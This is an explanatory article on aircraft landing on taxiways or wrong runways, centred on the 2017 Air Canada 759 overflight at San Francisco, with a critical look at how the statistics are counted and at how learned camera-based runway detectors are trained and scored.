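# Taxiways, roads and other runways mistaken for the landing runway: pilots' errors and learned runway detectors

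## What is a wrong-surface landing, and how does a learned detector find a runway?

Shortly before midnight on July 7, 2017, Air Canada flight 759, an Airbus A320 with 140 people aboard, had clearance to land on runway 28R at San Francisco International Airport but lined up with taxiway C, which runs parallel to it. Four airliners were on the taxiway, waiting to take off. The Airbus flew over the first, descended to about 60 feet above the ground and passed over the second before starting to climb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018).

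The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this kind of mistake a wrong-surface event. The article *Wrong-Surface Events* quotes the agency's definition, which covers any landing or takeoff, or attempt at one, on a taxiway or the wrong runway, and any landing or attempted landing at the wrong airport. A runway is wrong if it is not the cleared runway, the one that air traffic control has authorised the aircraft to use, so even a safe landing on the runway beside it counts.

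Wrong-surface events overlap with runway incursions, a better-known category. A runway incursion is the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway. FAA Safety Briefing's *Enhancing Surface Safety* (2021) classes "runway confusion", another name for the wrong-surface event, as a subcategory of either the runway incursion or the "surface incident". Surface incidents cover other unauthorised movements and other threats to flight safety on the airfield. A pilot who lands on the intended runway without permission commits a runway incursion but not a wrong-surface event. Air Canada 759 was a wrong-surface event that the magazine classes as a surface incident, so a count of incursions alone would omit it.

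The FAA's *Wrong Surface Landing Incidents* (2017), a notice to pilots, lists four kinds of incident: landing on a runway other than the cleared one, landing on a taxiway, lining up with either during the approach, and landing at the wrong airport. According to the notice, pilots who land on the wrong runway have often read the clearance back correctly. The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee (GAJSC), a US government and industry group, sorted 2,786 reports and found that approaches to the wrong runway were the most common, followed by wrong-runway landings, wrong-airport approaches and wrong-airport landings. Taxiway landings were the least common, although the famous San Francisco case involved a taxiway.

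A confuser is any feature of the scene that a person or machine can mistake for the intended runway. Taxiways and neighbouring runways are the obvious examples. Roads also count, although the FAA's definition has no category for them.

### What a runway looks like, and what a taxiway looks like

By day, a runway looks like a long, straight strip of pavement with white paint on it. The FAA's *Section 3. Airport Marking Aids and Signs*, part of the agency's manual for pilots, reserves white for runway markings and yellow for taxiways. Every runway has a number and a broken centreline as standard, and busier runways have more markings. A row of lengthwise stripes, which engineers of landing systems call the piano, runs across the threshold, the near end of the runway. In one of the two permitted patterns, the number of stripes indicates the runway's width, from four for 60 feet to sixteen for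 200 feet. Two broad white rectangles about 1,000 feet further on mark the aiming point. Runways for precision instrument approaches also have groups of bars at 500-foot intervals and continuous white stripes down both sides. A small airfield's runway may have neither the piano nor the aiming point, so a surface without them may still be a runway.

A taxiway has a single unbroken yellow line down its middle, 6 to 12 inches wide, and sometimes double yellow lines along its edges. From several miles out, a line that thin is much harder to see than a block of sixteen stripes, so the remaining cues are shape and size. According to the NTSB, runway 28R at San Francisco is 200 feet wide and taxiway C is 75 feet wide. But width helps only an observer who has something to compare it with. The FAA's table of runway stripes starts with 60-foot runways, so taxiway C is wider than some runways. It is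 also slightly longer than 28R, at 12,330 feet compared with 11,870.

At night most of the paint disappears and lights take over. The FAA's *Chapter 2. Aeronautical Lighting and Other Airport Visual Aids* describes the main kinds:

- Approach lights extend outwards from the threshold for 2,400 to 3,000 feet on precision instrument runways, and for about half that on simpler instrument runways. Some include flashers that fire in sequence, so that a ball of light seems to run towards the runway twice a second.
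- Green lights mark the threshold.
- White lights run down both edges of the runway. On instrument runways they turn yellow over the last 2,000 feet, or over the last half of a short runway.
- Some runways also have white centreline lights every 50 feet, with red ones mixed in over the last 3,000 feet and red alone over the last 1,000.
- Glidepath lights, in a row that normally stands to the left of the runway, show red or white according to whether the aircraft is too low or too high.

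Glidepath lights indicate only height. Pilots rely on the runway and its own lights to judge their position to the left or right, and the FAA tells them not to start descending by the glidepath lights until they have lined up with the runway by eye.

Taxiway lights are blue along the edges and, at some airports, green down the centre, according to *Airport Lighting*, Dauntless Software's text for student pilots. Their colour distinguishes them from runway lights more than their arrangement does. Taxiway C's green centreline lights were 50 feet apart, the same spacing that the FAA prescribes for the white centreline lights on a runway, and its blue edge lights stood only at the intersections with 28R. Anyone who didn't notice the colour would have seen a straight, evenly spaced row of lights on both surfaces. The view at night also varies, because controllers set the brightness of the lights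 and a pilot can ask for them on or off.

### Runway names, visual approaches and the localizer

A runway's number is its magnetic heading divided by ten and rounded. Runway 28R at San Francisco has a heading of 284 degrees. From the opposite end, the same pavement is runway 10L, because the heading differs by 180 degrees and left becomes right. Parallel runways have the same or nearly the same heading, so they usually share a number and are told apart by a letter. A pair uses L (left) and R (right), and a set of three adds C (centre). According to an FAA notice to pilots, parallel runways, including pairs with offset thresholds, contribute to more wrong-surface landings than any other layout.

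That painted letter is the only marking that distinguishes two otherwise similar parallel runways, and pilots can't read it until late in the approach. The crew of a Delta flight that landed at San Francisco just ahead of the Air Canada jet estimated that they were 300 feet up when they made out "28R" on the pavement. Until they can read it, pilots have to tell the runways apart by position, such as which one is on the right, nearer the terminal, or at the end of the course on the navigation display.

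How much this matters depends on the type of approach. On a visual approach, the crew flies by sight of the airport or of the aircraft ahead, with instruments at most as a backup. The usual backup for left-right alignment is the localizer, the part of the instrument landing system (ILS) that transmits a narrow radio beam along the extended centreline of one runway. A receiver tuned to it shows whether the aircraft is left or right of that line. The localizer for 28R has its own frequency, 111.7, so a crew that tunes it can check their alignment with 28R whatever the scene outside looks like. If the aircraft were lined up with a parallel taxiway, the receiver would show it off to one side. Air Canada's procedure required the crew to enter this frequency by hand, but the first officer missed the step.

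### From a picture to a position

Engineers have begun to build camera systems that do the visual part of this work. Aircraft can already land themselves by ILS, but Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025), in *LARD*, point out that the ground installations are costly and that such landings lower an airport's landing rate. They also have in mind a future airliner with one pilot, who could not do everything that two pilots now do in the last minutes of a flight. LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public set of images. The field needed one because Daedalean, a company that had published research on the problem with the American and European regulators, disclosed neither its networks nor its training images.

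The usual design has three stages, which *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) adopts from Daedalean. First, a learned runway detector, a neural network trained on labelled images, draws a rectangular box around the runway in the camera picture. The system crops the picture to that box, and the second stage locates the runway's four corners and sometimes its edge lines. The third stage uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and attitude from the corners, and needs no machine learning.

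The geometry rests on a standard equation for a camera. For each corner *i*,

$$\lambda_i u_i = K(R X_i + t)$$

where $X_i$ is the surveyed position of the corner on the ground, $u_i$ is the pixel at which it appears, $K$ holds the fixed properties of the camera and lens, $R$ and $t$ describe where the camera is and which way it points, and $\lambda_i$ is the distance to the corner along the camera's axis. Four corners supply eight measured numbers (a row and a column each). The unknowns in $R$ and $t$ number six: three for position and three for pitch, roll and yaw. A computer searches for the values that bring the predicted corners closest to the observed ones.

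In practice, the $X_i$ come from a database entry for a particular runway, so the calculation assumes that the picture shows that runway.

### Training and scoring a detector

A learned detector is trained on labelled examples, whereas older programs for finding runways looked for features their programmers had chosen, such as straight edges or known textures. The LARD training set has 14,433 synthetic views of 32 runways at 16 airports, rendered from Google Earth's satellite imagery. Each image is labelled with the pixel coordinates of the runway's four corners, which the image generator computes from the known coordinates of the runway and the position of the virtual camera. During training, the network proposes a box, and an algorithm measures how far it is from the labelled one and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal weights to shrink the difference. Nobody enters a rule about white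 paint or stripes, so the network may come to depend on the stripes, on grass on either side, or on any long grey quadrilateral near the middle of the frame, if that reduces the error on the training images. Its designers have to run experiments to find out which features it uses.

A trained detector attaches a confidence value to every box, and the system discards boxes below a threshold the engineer chooses. The detector can miss a labelled runway, leaving it without a matching box, or make a false detection by drawing a box where there is no runway. Suppose a test contains 100 runways and the detector returns 90 boxes, of which 80 match. It has missed 20 runways, for a recall of 0.80, and made 10 false detections, for a precision of 80/90, or 0.89. A lower confidence threshold generally means fewer misses and more false detections. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the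 area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The mean of AP over several classes of object, or over several required degrees of overlap between box and label, is called mAP.

Any such score holds only for the conditions of the test. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain (ODD). For LARD, Ducoffe and colleagues set distances of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, descent angles of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and at most 4 degrees to either side of the centreline. The runway must have a piano and be fully visible, in clear daylight. The aircraft must also be inside the approach cone (the volume those distances and angles enclose) of only one runway. A midnight approach to San Francisco is outside this domain because it is dark, and an approach to one of two close parallel runways can be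 outside it because the aircraft is in both cones. Bougacha and colleagues have since extended LARD to airports with several runways, but not to darkness or bad weather. A high AP within either domain is therefore no evidence of how a detector would perform on a night like that of Air Canada 759.

### Two different errors

A detector makes a false detection when it marks a runway where there is none, for example by boxing a taxiway or a stretch of motorway. Wrong-target selection means choosing a real runway other than the one the aircraft was cleared to land on. People confuse the two because both can end with an aircraft on the wrong pavement, but they call for different evidence. An image with enough detail can show whether a surface is a runway, but not whether the aircraft may land there, because the clearance comes by radio. The system therefore needs the clearance as a separate input,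 and a way to match "28R" to one of the boxes in the image.

AP measures only the former error. If an image shows two labelled parallel runways and the detector boxes both tightly, it gets a perfect score, regardless of which runway the aircraft was cleared to land on. The geometry stage may not help either. San Francisco's 28L and 28R are both 200 feet wide, and their lengths differ by about 4 percent. If the equation is given the pixels of 28L and the surveyed corners of 28R, it will return a plausible position, displaced sideways by roughly the distance between the two runways, so an aircraft heading for 28L would appear to be lined up with 28R. The same stage could, in principle, reject a 75-foot-wide taxiway, because it fits the dimensions of a 200-foot-wide runway so badly. Lining up with the wrong runway, the more common human error, may therefore be harder for this kind of system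 to detect from the image alone than lining up with a taxiway.

Real events can combine the two. The Air Canada captain told investigators that he had mistaken runway 28R for 28L, and taxiway C for 28R. He mistook a taxiway for a runway after misidentifying a real runway.

Pilots and detectors receive an image of the same scene but process it differently, so what misleads a pilot will not necessarily fool a detector. A pilot interprets the scene with memories of earlier landings, a briefing and a controller's voice in mind, perhaps after nineteen hours without sleep, and is subject to expectation bias, the tendency to perceive what one expects and to discount cues against it. A detector of the LARD type processes one frame at a time, with weights fixed by its training images. The contributing factors that GAJSC found include distraction, task saturation, complacency and flawed communication,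 none of which has an obvious counterpart in such a network. Lighting and the visual similarity of nearby surfaces are properties of the scene, so they could plausibly affect both pilots and detectors. For detectors, even this is a hypothesis, but it could be tested fairly easily by rendering the same approach with and without a taxiway beside the runway and counting the false detections.

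## How often do aircraft use the wrong surface, and where?

In the United States, pilots approach or land on a wrong surface about five times a week and take off from one about once a week. GAJSC bases these averages on FAA totals of 1,641 approaches and landings and 326 departures from October 2016 to December 2022. This appears to be the latest published count that covers only wrong-surface events.

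The figures for 2024 and 2025 cover runway incursions of every kind. In 2024 the FAA documented 1,667 incursions at airports with control towers, out of 56.6 million takeoffs and landings, according to *Bizav Safety Experts Share Tips on Preventing Runway Incursions* (2025) from NBAA, the US trade association for business aviation. In 2025 the total fell by about 1 percent, but severe incursions, which involve a near-collision or a significant chance of one, rose by 44 percent, according to AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*. The FAA recorded only nine severe cases in fiscal 2024, so a 44 percent rise would be about four more.

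Neither total is a count of wrong-surface events, because incursions include stray vehicles and leave out cases like Air Canada 759. AIN's *FAA Progressing on Runway Safety Recommendations* (2025) reports that the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA has no integrated way of analysing its incursion data.

Older counts differ. After an FAA safety summit in August 2018, NBAA (2018) reported 596 wrong-surface approaches and landings for fiscal years 2016 to 2018. (US fiscal year 2016 began on October 1, 2015.) The article *Wrong-Surface Events* gives 557 for the same three years, plus 464 departures. *Wrong Surface* (Beatty, 2018), a message from the head of the Flight Safety Foundation, cites FAA figures of 330 and 331 for fiscal 2016 alone. The earliest count comes from *Airport Surface Event Analysis for Airport Design* (Derrick, Dziedzic and colleagues,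 2012), a study for the FAA, which found 372 cases between January 2006 and September 2011: 261 landings, 110 takeoffs and one case involving a vehicle.

| Stated period | Arrivals | Departures | Arrivals per year | Departures per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2016 to Dec 2022 | 1,641 | 326 | 263 | 52 | GAJSC |
| Fiscal 2016 to 2018 | 596 | not given | 199 | | NBAA |
| Fiscal 2016 to 2018 | 557 | 464 | 186 | 155 | *Wrong-Surface Events* |
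| Fiscal 2016 | 330 | 331 | 330 | 331 | Beatty |
| Jan 2006 to Sep 2011 | 261 | 110 | 45 | 19 | Derrick and colleagues |

Each yearly figure is simply a total divided by its stated period. Wrong-surface arrivals almost certainly didn't rise sevenfold, fall by almost half and rise again, as the columns would suggest if read as a history.

### Why the counts disagree

The counts include different events, which explains much of the gap between the oldest and the rest. Derrick and colleagues counted aircraft that landed on or took off from the wrong pavement, including a few touch-and-goes and aborted takeoffs. The later arrival counts also include crews who lined up with the wrong surface and then corrected the mistake. The 2012 study drew mainly on airports certified for airline service, so it also missed many small fields.

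Journalists have sometimes confused approaches with landings. AVweb's *FAA Warns Against Wrong-Surface Landings* describes the 596 aircraft as having "landed or almost landed" in the wrong place, but Flight Safety Australia reported that all 596 had landed. GAJSC reports as good news that none of the wrong-surface approaches in its study ended in a landing on the wrong surface. This is less reassuring than it sounds because the study puts landings in separate categories, where any approach that ended on the wrong surface would presumably have been counted.

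GAJSC's figure of 2,786 may also count some events more than once, because it combines mandatory and voluntary reports, and a pilot and a controller can each report the same approach. Derrick and colleagues had to remove duplicates even between two of the FAA's own databases, because one held the first notifications of events that the other recorded in full. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of US airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA, warns in its *Approach and Landing Misalignment Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2021) that the number of voluntary reports varies with the reporting culture of an operator or region and need not reflect the actual rate of events. The 2,786 reports are therefore useful for sorting events into types, but a poor basis for estimating how often those events happen.

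The stated periods are also unreliable. The FAA presented the figure of 596 at a summit on August 21, 2018, more than five weeks before fiscal 2018 ended. AVweb and Flight Safety Australia both gave the period as two years, and Flight Safety Australia added that this was one event every second day. But 596 events in two years would be close to six a week. One every second day fits the nearly three years from October 2015 to the summit. Plane & Pilot's *FAA Highlights Big Hazard* assigns the figure of 557 to both a two-year period and fiscal 2016 in the same sentence. That figure may be an earlier count from the running total that later reached 596. *CFS Panel* (2018), from the air traffic controllers' union NATCA, gives a little over 1,000 events in two and a half years, which is close to the sum of 557 and 464.

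The fiscal 2016 figures are the hardest to reconcile. If 331 of the 464 wrong-surface departures happened that year, only 133 remain for the next two, a drop to fewer than 70 a year. Arrivals would have dropped from 330 to about 115 a year, yet still averaged 263 over the longer period that GAJSC covers. More likely, the FAA changed what it counted, or someone attached the wrong dates to a total.

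The number of runway incursions depends heavily on how they are counted. Derrick and colleagues report 370 for fiscal 2007 and 1,009 for fiscal 2008, when the FAA adopted the broader international definition. The rate per million takeoffs and landings almost tripled, from 6.05 to 17.23. In August 2011, a regional jet stood at Charlotte, North Carolina, for three hours and forty minutes with its tail a few feet over a hold line. The FAA logged 157 incursions, one for each takeoff or landing in that time, and later reclassified the episode as a non-event. Without those 157, the national total for the year would have been 16 percent lower.

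Comparisons within a single count are much safer. GAJSC's arrivals and departures cover the same years, so it is reasonable to say that reported arrivals outnumber reported departures by about five to one. The less frequent departure errors can still be severe, as when a wrong-runway takeoff killed 49 people at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. Regulators and industry bodies have warned of an increasing trend since 2017, but these totals can't confirm it.

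Even the ranking of event types differs between studies. Taxiway landings come last in GAJSC's study, but Derrick and colleagues found 116 of them and 145 landings on wrong runways, so taxiways accounted for 44 percent of the landings in their data. They also found 39 takeoffs from taxiways and 71 from wrong runways. The two studies cover different years and different sets of airports, and either could explain the difference. Taxiway landings may be a small share of all reported events but a large share of completed wrong-surface landings at airports with airline service.

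### What the shares do and don't show

Sources agree more closely on the shares than on the totals. General aviation, roughly all civil flying apart from airlines and charter operators, accounts for 83 percent of wrong-surface arrivals and 87 percent of wrong-surface departures in GAJSC's figures. Other sources put its share between 85 and 90 percent. A safety card from the controllers' union, NATCA (2021), reports that 87 percent of wrong-surface arrivals happened in daylight and 97 percent in visibility of at least three miles. Flight Safety Australia gives 89 percent for daylight and AVweb gives over 90, and both report that about 75 percent happened at parallel runways.

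So the typical event is a light aircraft at the wrong runway on a clear day, which is not much like Air Canada 759. These shares of events don't show that clear days are dangerous, or that private pilots are more likely than airline pilots to make this mistake, because they don't account for exposure, meaning how much flying is done on clear days or by private pilots.

Suppose there are a million flights and 100 wrong-surface events, 89 of them by day. If 90 percent of the flights are also by day, then 900,000 day flights produce 89 events, or 99 per million, and 100,000 night flights produce 11, or 110 per million. Night is slightly the riskier time, although almost nine events in ten happened in daylight. Other assumptions about exposure give very different answers:

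| Flights by day | Events per million day flights | Events per million night flights |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 111 | 55 |
| 90% | 99 | 110 |
| 95% | 94 | 220 |

With the same 89 percent, a day flight could have twice the risk of a night flight or less than half of it, depending on the share of flights made by day. The differences between the published shares also matter. If 90 percent of flights are by day, night is riskier than day if the daylight share is 87 percent, but safer if it is 91 percent.

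The figure for good visibility has a similar problem. Many of the 97 percent may have happened in good visibility because that is when crews fly visual approaches and choose a runway by eye.

Parallel runways probably do make these errors more likely, but the 75 percent doesn't show by how much. Many of the busiest airports have parallel runways, and if three-quarters of all landings took place at airports that have them, the figure would be unremarkable. There is still reason to expect a real effect, because the Commercial Aviation Safety Team points out that the flight paths to two parallel runways are so close together that a misalignment is difficult to detect early. Paths to runways that point in different directions may be miles apart. *Wrong Surface Landings* (Cardosi, 2019), a presentation by a human-factors specialist at the US Department of Transportation, singles out parallel runways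 with centrelines less than 1,000 feet apart as particularly troublesome.

It is also hard to tell how much airport size matters. NATCA places 81 percent of wrong-surface arrivals at towers of level 9 or lower, on an FAA scale of traffic and complexity that runs up to 12. We would expect a large share there, because small and medium-sized towers far outnumber those at the top levels and handle much of the country's general aviation. The card also lists 155 facilities with three or more wrong-surface arrivals, about three in ten of the roughly 520 US airports with civilian towers. NBAA's *Small Operator Safety* describes events at the busiest airports and at some of the smallest. According to AVweb's *New Airport Alerts Show Danger Hot Spots*, the FAA began publishing arrival alert notices for 11 airports. These charts show pilots the view on final approach to a runway that others have missed.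 OPSGROUP, an association of flight operators and crews, counts 41 airports with a history of misalignment. A fair ranking would still need the number of landings at each airport, because three events in 20,000 landings are far more worrying than three in 400,000.

Nationally, there is very roughly one reported wrong-surface arrival for every 108,000 landings. This estimate compares GAJSC's count of 263 such arrivals a year with about 28.3 million landings in 2024, half of that year's 56.6 million takeoffs and landings. The two counts come from different years and may not cover the same airports, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

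### Europe and the world's airlines

The best-known international figure comes from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. IATA found 164 usable reports of incorrect line-ups in its safety database, according to *Wrong-Surface Events*. That was one report per 156,088 flights, or one every four and a half days, which implies about 25.6 million flights over two years. The rate's similarity to the rough American one is probably a coincidence, because IATA's reports come only from airlines, whereas more than four-fifths of the American arrivals involve general aviation.

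For Europe, the same article cites a safety bulletin that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued in February 2018. European operators had reported 82 approaches to or landings at an incorrect airfield between 2007 and 2017, or seven or eight a year. IATA's airlines, which fly worldwide, filed about 80 reports a year. Their wider coverage explains some of the difference, but the categories may differ as well. The article's wording suggests wrong airports, while the title of EASA's bulletin refers to incorrect airport surfaces, which would include taxiways and neighbouring runways. Because it is unclear which of these the 82 reports cover, the figures are not good evidence that European crews make the mistake less often.

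### Is the airport to blame?

The FAA commissioned the 2012 study to find out whether airport design contributes to accidents and incidents. Eight analysts, each with at least a private pilot certificate, reviewed about 7,200 surface events. They examined more than 600 reports more closely, kept 129 with a possible link to design and later dropped six of those. Design contributed to 36 of the remaining 123 events but was not the primary cause of any.

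A few years later, an FAA notice to pilots listed airport geometry, communication and expectation bias among the most common precursors of wrong-surface landings.

The conflict is smaller than it looks because a precursor is a condition that was present beforehand and need not be the primary cause. If a pilot lines up with the left runway instead of the right, an investigator will normally name the pilot's error as the cause, even if the two runways look alike. Investigators who look for primary causes will therefore tend to find that the airport was not at fault.

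The close examination also concentrated on what the NTSB defines as accidents and incidents. Only six of the 372 wrong-surface cases came from the NTSB's database, so most probably never got that scrutiny. Derrick and colleagues mainly describe design factors that made accidents worse without misleading anyone, such as the concrete bases of runway signs that aircraft hit in Idaho and Florida after something else had gone wrong.

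Fairbanks, Alaska, is an exception. The unmarked safety area at the end of a runway there was made of the same material as the neighbouring ski strip. Vehicles leaving the strip drove into the safety area in 2008, and in 2010 a Cessna pilot taxied across a safety area and into the approach end of a runway. The study includes Fairbanks among its examples, and the safety area there fully qualifies as a confuser.

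The 2012 result is therefore weak evidence against the later view. The evidence for that view is better but has gaps. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team describes parallel runways as a theme throughout its reports but says it did not specifically track them. The closest thing to an intervention that Cardosi describes is the naming of runways at Miami, where pilots began lining up with a new runway before it opened. The planners considered several names and chose 8L and 8R for the two runways that pilots would see as a pair, and 9 for the third. Cardosi reports that this solved the problem but gives no before-and-after counts. At Seattle-Tacoma, where crews repeatedly mistook a wide parallel taxiway for a runway, a painted X did not end the mistakes.

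Healey, Debban and colleagues (2026) found in *Runway Incursion Mitigation Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Summary Report* that 98 problem locations had an average of 77 percent fewer incursions after airports altered them under a construction programme. The FAA's list of layouts that confuse pilots includes two runway thresholds close together and taxiways that lead straight from the parking area to a runway. Most of these features mislead pilots who are taxiing rather than those choosing a runway from five miles out.

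Even for taxiing pilots, the 77 percent probably overstates the benefit. The FAA picked the locations because they had many incursions. Some had just been unlucky, and their numbers would have fallen without any construction. To separate the effect of construction from luck, the FAA would have to compare the altered locations with equally bad ones that it left alone. For approaches, the equivalent would be to compare wrong-surface events per landing at closely spaced and widely spaced parallel runways.

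## Why did a taxiway look like a runway at San Francisco in 2017?

The layout that misled Air Canada's crew was temporary. San Francisco had been closing runway 28L every night since February 2017 to resurface it, which changed the view on both sides of 28R, the landing runway. The lights of 28L, on the left, went out at about 23:12, and airliners waiting to take off from 28R queued on taxiway C, on the right. When 28L was open, departing aircraft used taxiway F to reach the end of that runway.

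Flight 759 was due to land at 23:03, nine minutes before the lights went out, but it left Toronto late and reached San Francisco almost an hour behind schedule.

### From the final waypoint to the taxiway

The crew followed a route stored in the flight computer as far as a final waypoint, 3.6 nautical miles from the airport's seawall. From there the captain, who was flying, had to turn 14 degrees right to line up with runway 28R and continue by eye. He made the turn but lined up with taxiway C instead. The NTSB reconstructed the rest from the flight recorder, radar and a security camera, and measured distances from the seawall because a taxiway has no threshold.

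| Time | Height | Distance from seawall | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:51:11 | 3,500 ft | 11.5 nm before | Controller clears the flight to land on 28R |
| 23:53:28 | 1,300 ft | 6.0 nm before | Captain disconnects the autopilot |
| 23:54:28 | 1,100 ft | 3.6 nm before | Aircraft passes the final waypoint and lines up with taxiway C |
| 23:55:45 | 300 ft | 4,000 ft before | Crew ask about lights on the runway |
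| 23:55:52 | 200 ft | 2,300 ft before | Controller confirms that 28R is clear |
| 23:55:59 | 150 ft | 500 ft before | A pilot on the taxiway asks where the aircraft is going |
| 23:56:03 | 100 ft | 450 ft past | Aircraft passes over the first airliner, a Boeing 787 |
| 23:56:05 | 89 ft | 850 ft past | Crew advance the throttles to go around |
| 23:56:07 | 60 ft | 1,250 ft past | Aircraft passes over the second airliner, an Airbus A340 |
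| 23:56:09 | 130 ft | 1,700 ft past | Controller orders a go-around |
| 23:56:11 | 200 ft | 2,200 ft past | Aircraft passes over the third airliner, a Boeing 787 |
| 23:56:12 | 250 ft | 2,600 ft past | Aircraft passes over the fourth airliner, a Boeing 737 |

The go-around came 97 seconds after the final waypoint. For about the first half-minute, the captain was probably the only one looking outside, while the first officer entered the altitude and heading they would need if they abandoned the landing. The captain had also asked him to set the runway heading, which he couldn't find on the approach chart and had to look up on another chart.

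The captain noticed lights across the surface ahead and told the first officer to check that the runway was clear. By the first officer's account, this happened between 1,100 and 600 feet. The aircraft went below 600 feet at 23:55:07, so at least 38 seconds passed before the first officer called the controller. A single controller was handling both landing and taxiing aircraft on the same frequency, and people had been talking on it throughout the minute before the call.

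When the first officer got through, he told the controller that "we see some lights on the runway there, across the runway" and asked whether they were still cleared to land. The controller had just checked 28R, looked again and replied that nobody was on it but them. This was correct, but the first officer had assumed in his question that the surface ahead was 28R. If the crew had asked which surface they were lined up with, the controller would have had a reason to look at the aircraft instead of the runway. The answer may still have helped. The first officer said it made him think something was wrong, because he could see lights on a surface that was supposed to be empty.

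The Airbus kept sinking for about two seconds after the crew advanced the throttles, and its wheels were 60 feet above the ground when it was over the A340. The Airbus's fuselage was 5 feet higher than its wheels, and the A340's tail is 55 feet high, so there were about 10 feet between the fuselage and the tail. Investigators also estimated the separation from the security video, using the known size of the A340's tail fin as a scale, and got 13.5 feet. The image was small and grainy, so they gave the separation as 10 to 20 feet. They couldn't tell how far to one side the Airbus had passed.

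Early accounts give slightly different heights. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Releases Update on Approach to SFO Taxiway Incident*, from August 2017, puts the start of the go-around at about 85 feet and the lowest point at 59 feet, because the investigators had not yet corrected the recorder's readings. The captain thought he had begun the go-around at about 400 feet, half a mile from the runway. Neither pilot recalled seeing any aircraft on the taxiway.

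### Why the crew chose the right-hand surface

On a normal night, a pilot approaching San Francisco from this direction sees two parallel runways with their lights on, and 28R is the one on the right. The Air Canada crew expected that view. The captain had landed there many times and had never seen 28L dark. Two nights earlier, the first officer had landed on 28R at 23:05, eighteen minutes before the airport closed 28L for the night.

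With runway 28L dark, the fully lit runway 28R and taxiway C, with its centreline lights and row of airliners, could pass for a pair of runways. The captain took 28R for 28L and the taxiway for 28R. In effect, his rule was to land on the right-hand surface of the two, which works whenever both runways are lit but that night led him to the taxiway.

A crew who believe 28L is in use also have a reason to keep away from it. An industry analysis cited by the NTSB found that aircraft landing on 28R tended to fly further right of course when 28L was open than when it was closed.

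Construction lighting on the closed runway probably added to the confusion. Twenty-eight portable lighting units stood around the construction zone, each up to 30 feet high with four 1,000-watt lamps. The NTSB compared their appearance to the lighting of a ramp, the area where aircraft park. If the area to the left of 28R had been dark, the captain might have wondered where the other runway was, but a brightly lit work site could pass for another part of the airport.

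### The cues for and against a runway

The cues come mainly from the NTSB's analysis, which compares the lights on and around taxiway C with those a runway would have had.

| In view | Why it fitted a runway | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Wingtip lights of the second and third airliners | About 200 feet apart, the width of 28R | Red and green, where runway edge lights are white |
| Flashing red beacons on the airliners | Resembled parts of an approach lighting system | The centre bars and flashers of 28R's approach lights are white |
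| Airliners in a straight line | Suggested the outline or centreline of a runway | The first stood crosswise |
| Taxiway centreline lights | Ran the full length of the surface | Green, where a runway's are white |
| Runway and approach lights to the left | 28L would have shown them if open | They belonged to 28R |
| Glidepath lights to the left | Stood on the expected side and indicated a normal descent | They belonged to 28R |
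| Guard lights in the pavement | No resemblance | Flashing yellow, to stop taxiing aircraft before a crossing runway |
| Missing lights | No resemblance | No approach or touchdown lights, no full-length edge lights, no glidepath lights of its own |
| Missing paint | No resemblance | No runway markings, though the crew could see this only from low down |

Two pairs of wingtip lights may have done much to make taxiway C look like a runway. Most of the taxiway had no edge lights, so the crew had little chance of seeing at night how narrow it was. The A340 and the 787 behind it each had a wingspan of about 200 feet, which was also the width of the runway the crew were looking for. Their wingtip lights could therefore make the taxiway look as wide as the runway. The first officer said he thought he saw runway edge lights.

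The glidepath lights also misled the crew. They stand to the left of 28R, so they were also to the left of an aircraft approaching taxiway C. Interviews and flight data suggest that the captain used them. His descent angle after the final waypoint was between 2.1 and 3.2 degrees, and the lights are set for 3 degrees. He was following 28R's guidance toward the taxiway beside it, and a normal descent would have reassured him that he was in the right place.

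Most of the evidence for a runway was in the spacing of the lights, their straightness and which side they were on. The evidence against it was mostly colour or missing features, and the NTSB points out that people find it inherently difficult to notice when something is missing. Pilots who have already decided that they are looking at a runway have no particular reason to check whether it has touchdown lights.

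The pilots' failure to act on colour is harder to explain, because both remembered colour cues, including the green centreline lights. They also knew that green meant a taxiway, since the taxiways at Toronto, where they were based, have green centreline lights at about the same spacing. If they remembered correctly, they saw the strongest evidence against a runway and continued the approach anyway. The NTSB attributes this to expectation bias.

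According to the report's analysis, the captain's description of lights across the runway fits the yellow guard lights, which he assumed came from an aircraft. The report's summary, though, says the crew asked about the lights of the airliners on the taxiway. Either way, the captain treated the lights as a possible obstruction on the intended runway rather than as a sign that he was approaching the wrong surface.

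How much each cue contributed is a matter of judgement. The investigators' tests covered the aircraft's path and a possible cockpit alert, but not how pilots perceive such a scene. The pilots said that the taxiway looked like a runway, but the investigators inferred that the airliners' wingtip lights and beacons resembled features of a runway. Separating the cues would take a simulator experiment in which crews fly the same approach with and without the queue of airliners, and with 28L's lights on and off.

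### Why the X on the closed runway went unnoticed

The airport had put a lighted white X at each end of 28L. Each X was 20.5 feet square, about a tenth of the runway's width, and flashed on for 2.5 seconds and off for 2.5. Neither the Air Canada pilots nor the crew of the Delta flight that landed just before them saw the X. It was certainly working, since a pilot in the third airliner on the taxiway noticed it and its flashes appear on the security video.

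The direction the X faces was a large part of the problem. The marker stands upright, facing pilots approaching the closed runway, to stop them landing there. According to a 1987 FAA technical note on how the design came about, an upright X would not be visible from all directions. Air Canada's crew were approaching a surface two places to the right of the closed runway, so the X was outside their direct field of view.

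The X flashed once every five seconds, or about 18 times while the Airbus flew from the final waypoint to the seawall. That is plenty for someone looking at the end of 28L, but the NTSB thought the rate might be too slow to attract the attention of someone looking elsewhere. It suggested strobes, a varied flash pattern or lights that appear to move. According to the 1987 note, a strobe-lighted X had already been developed for San Francisco.

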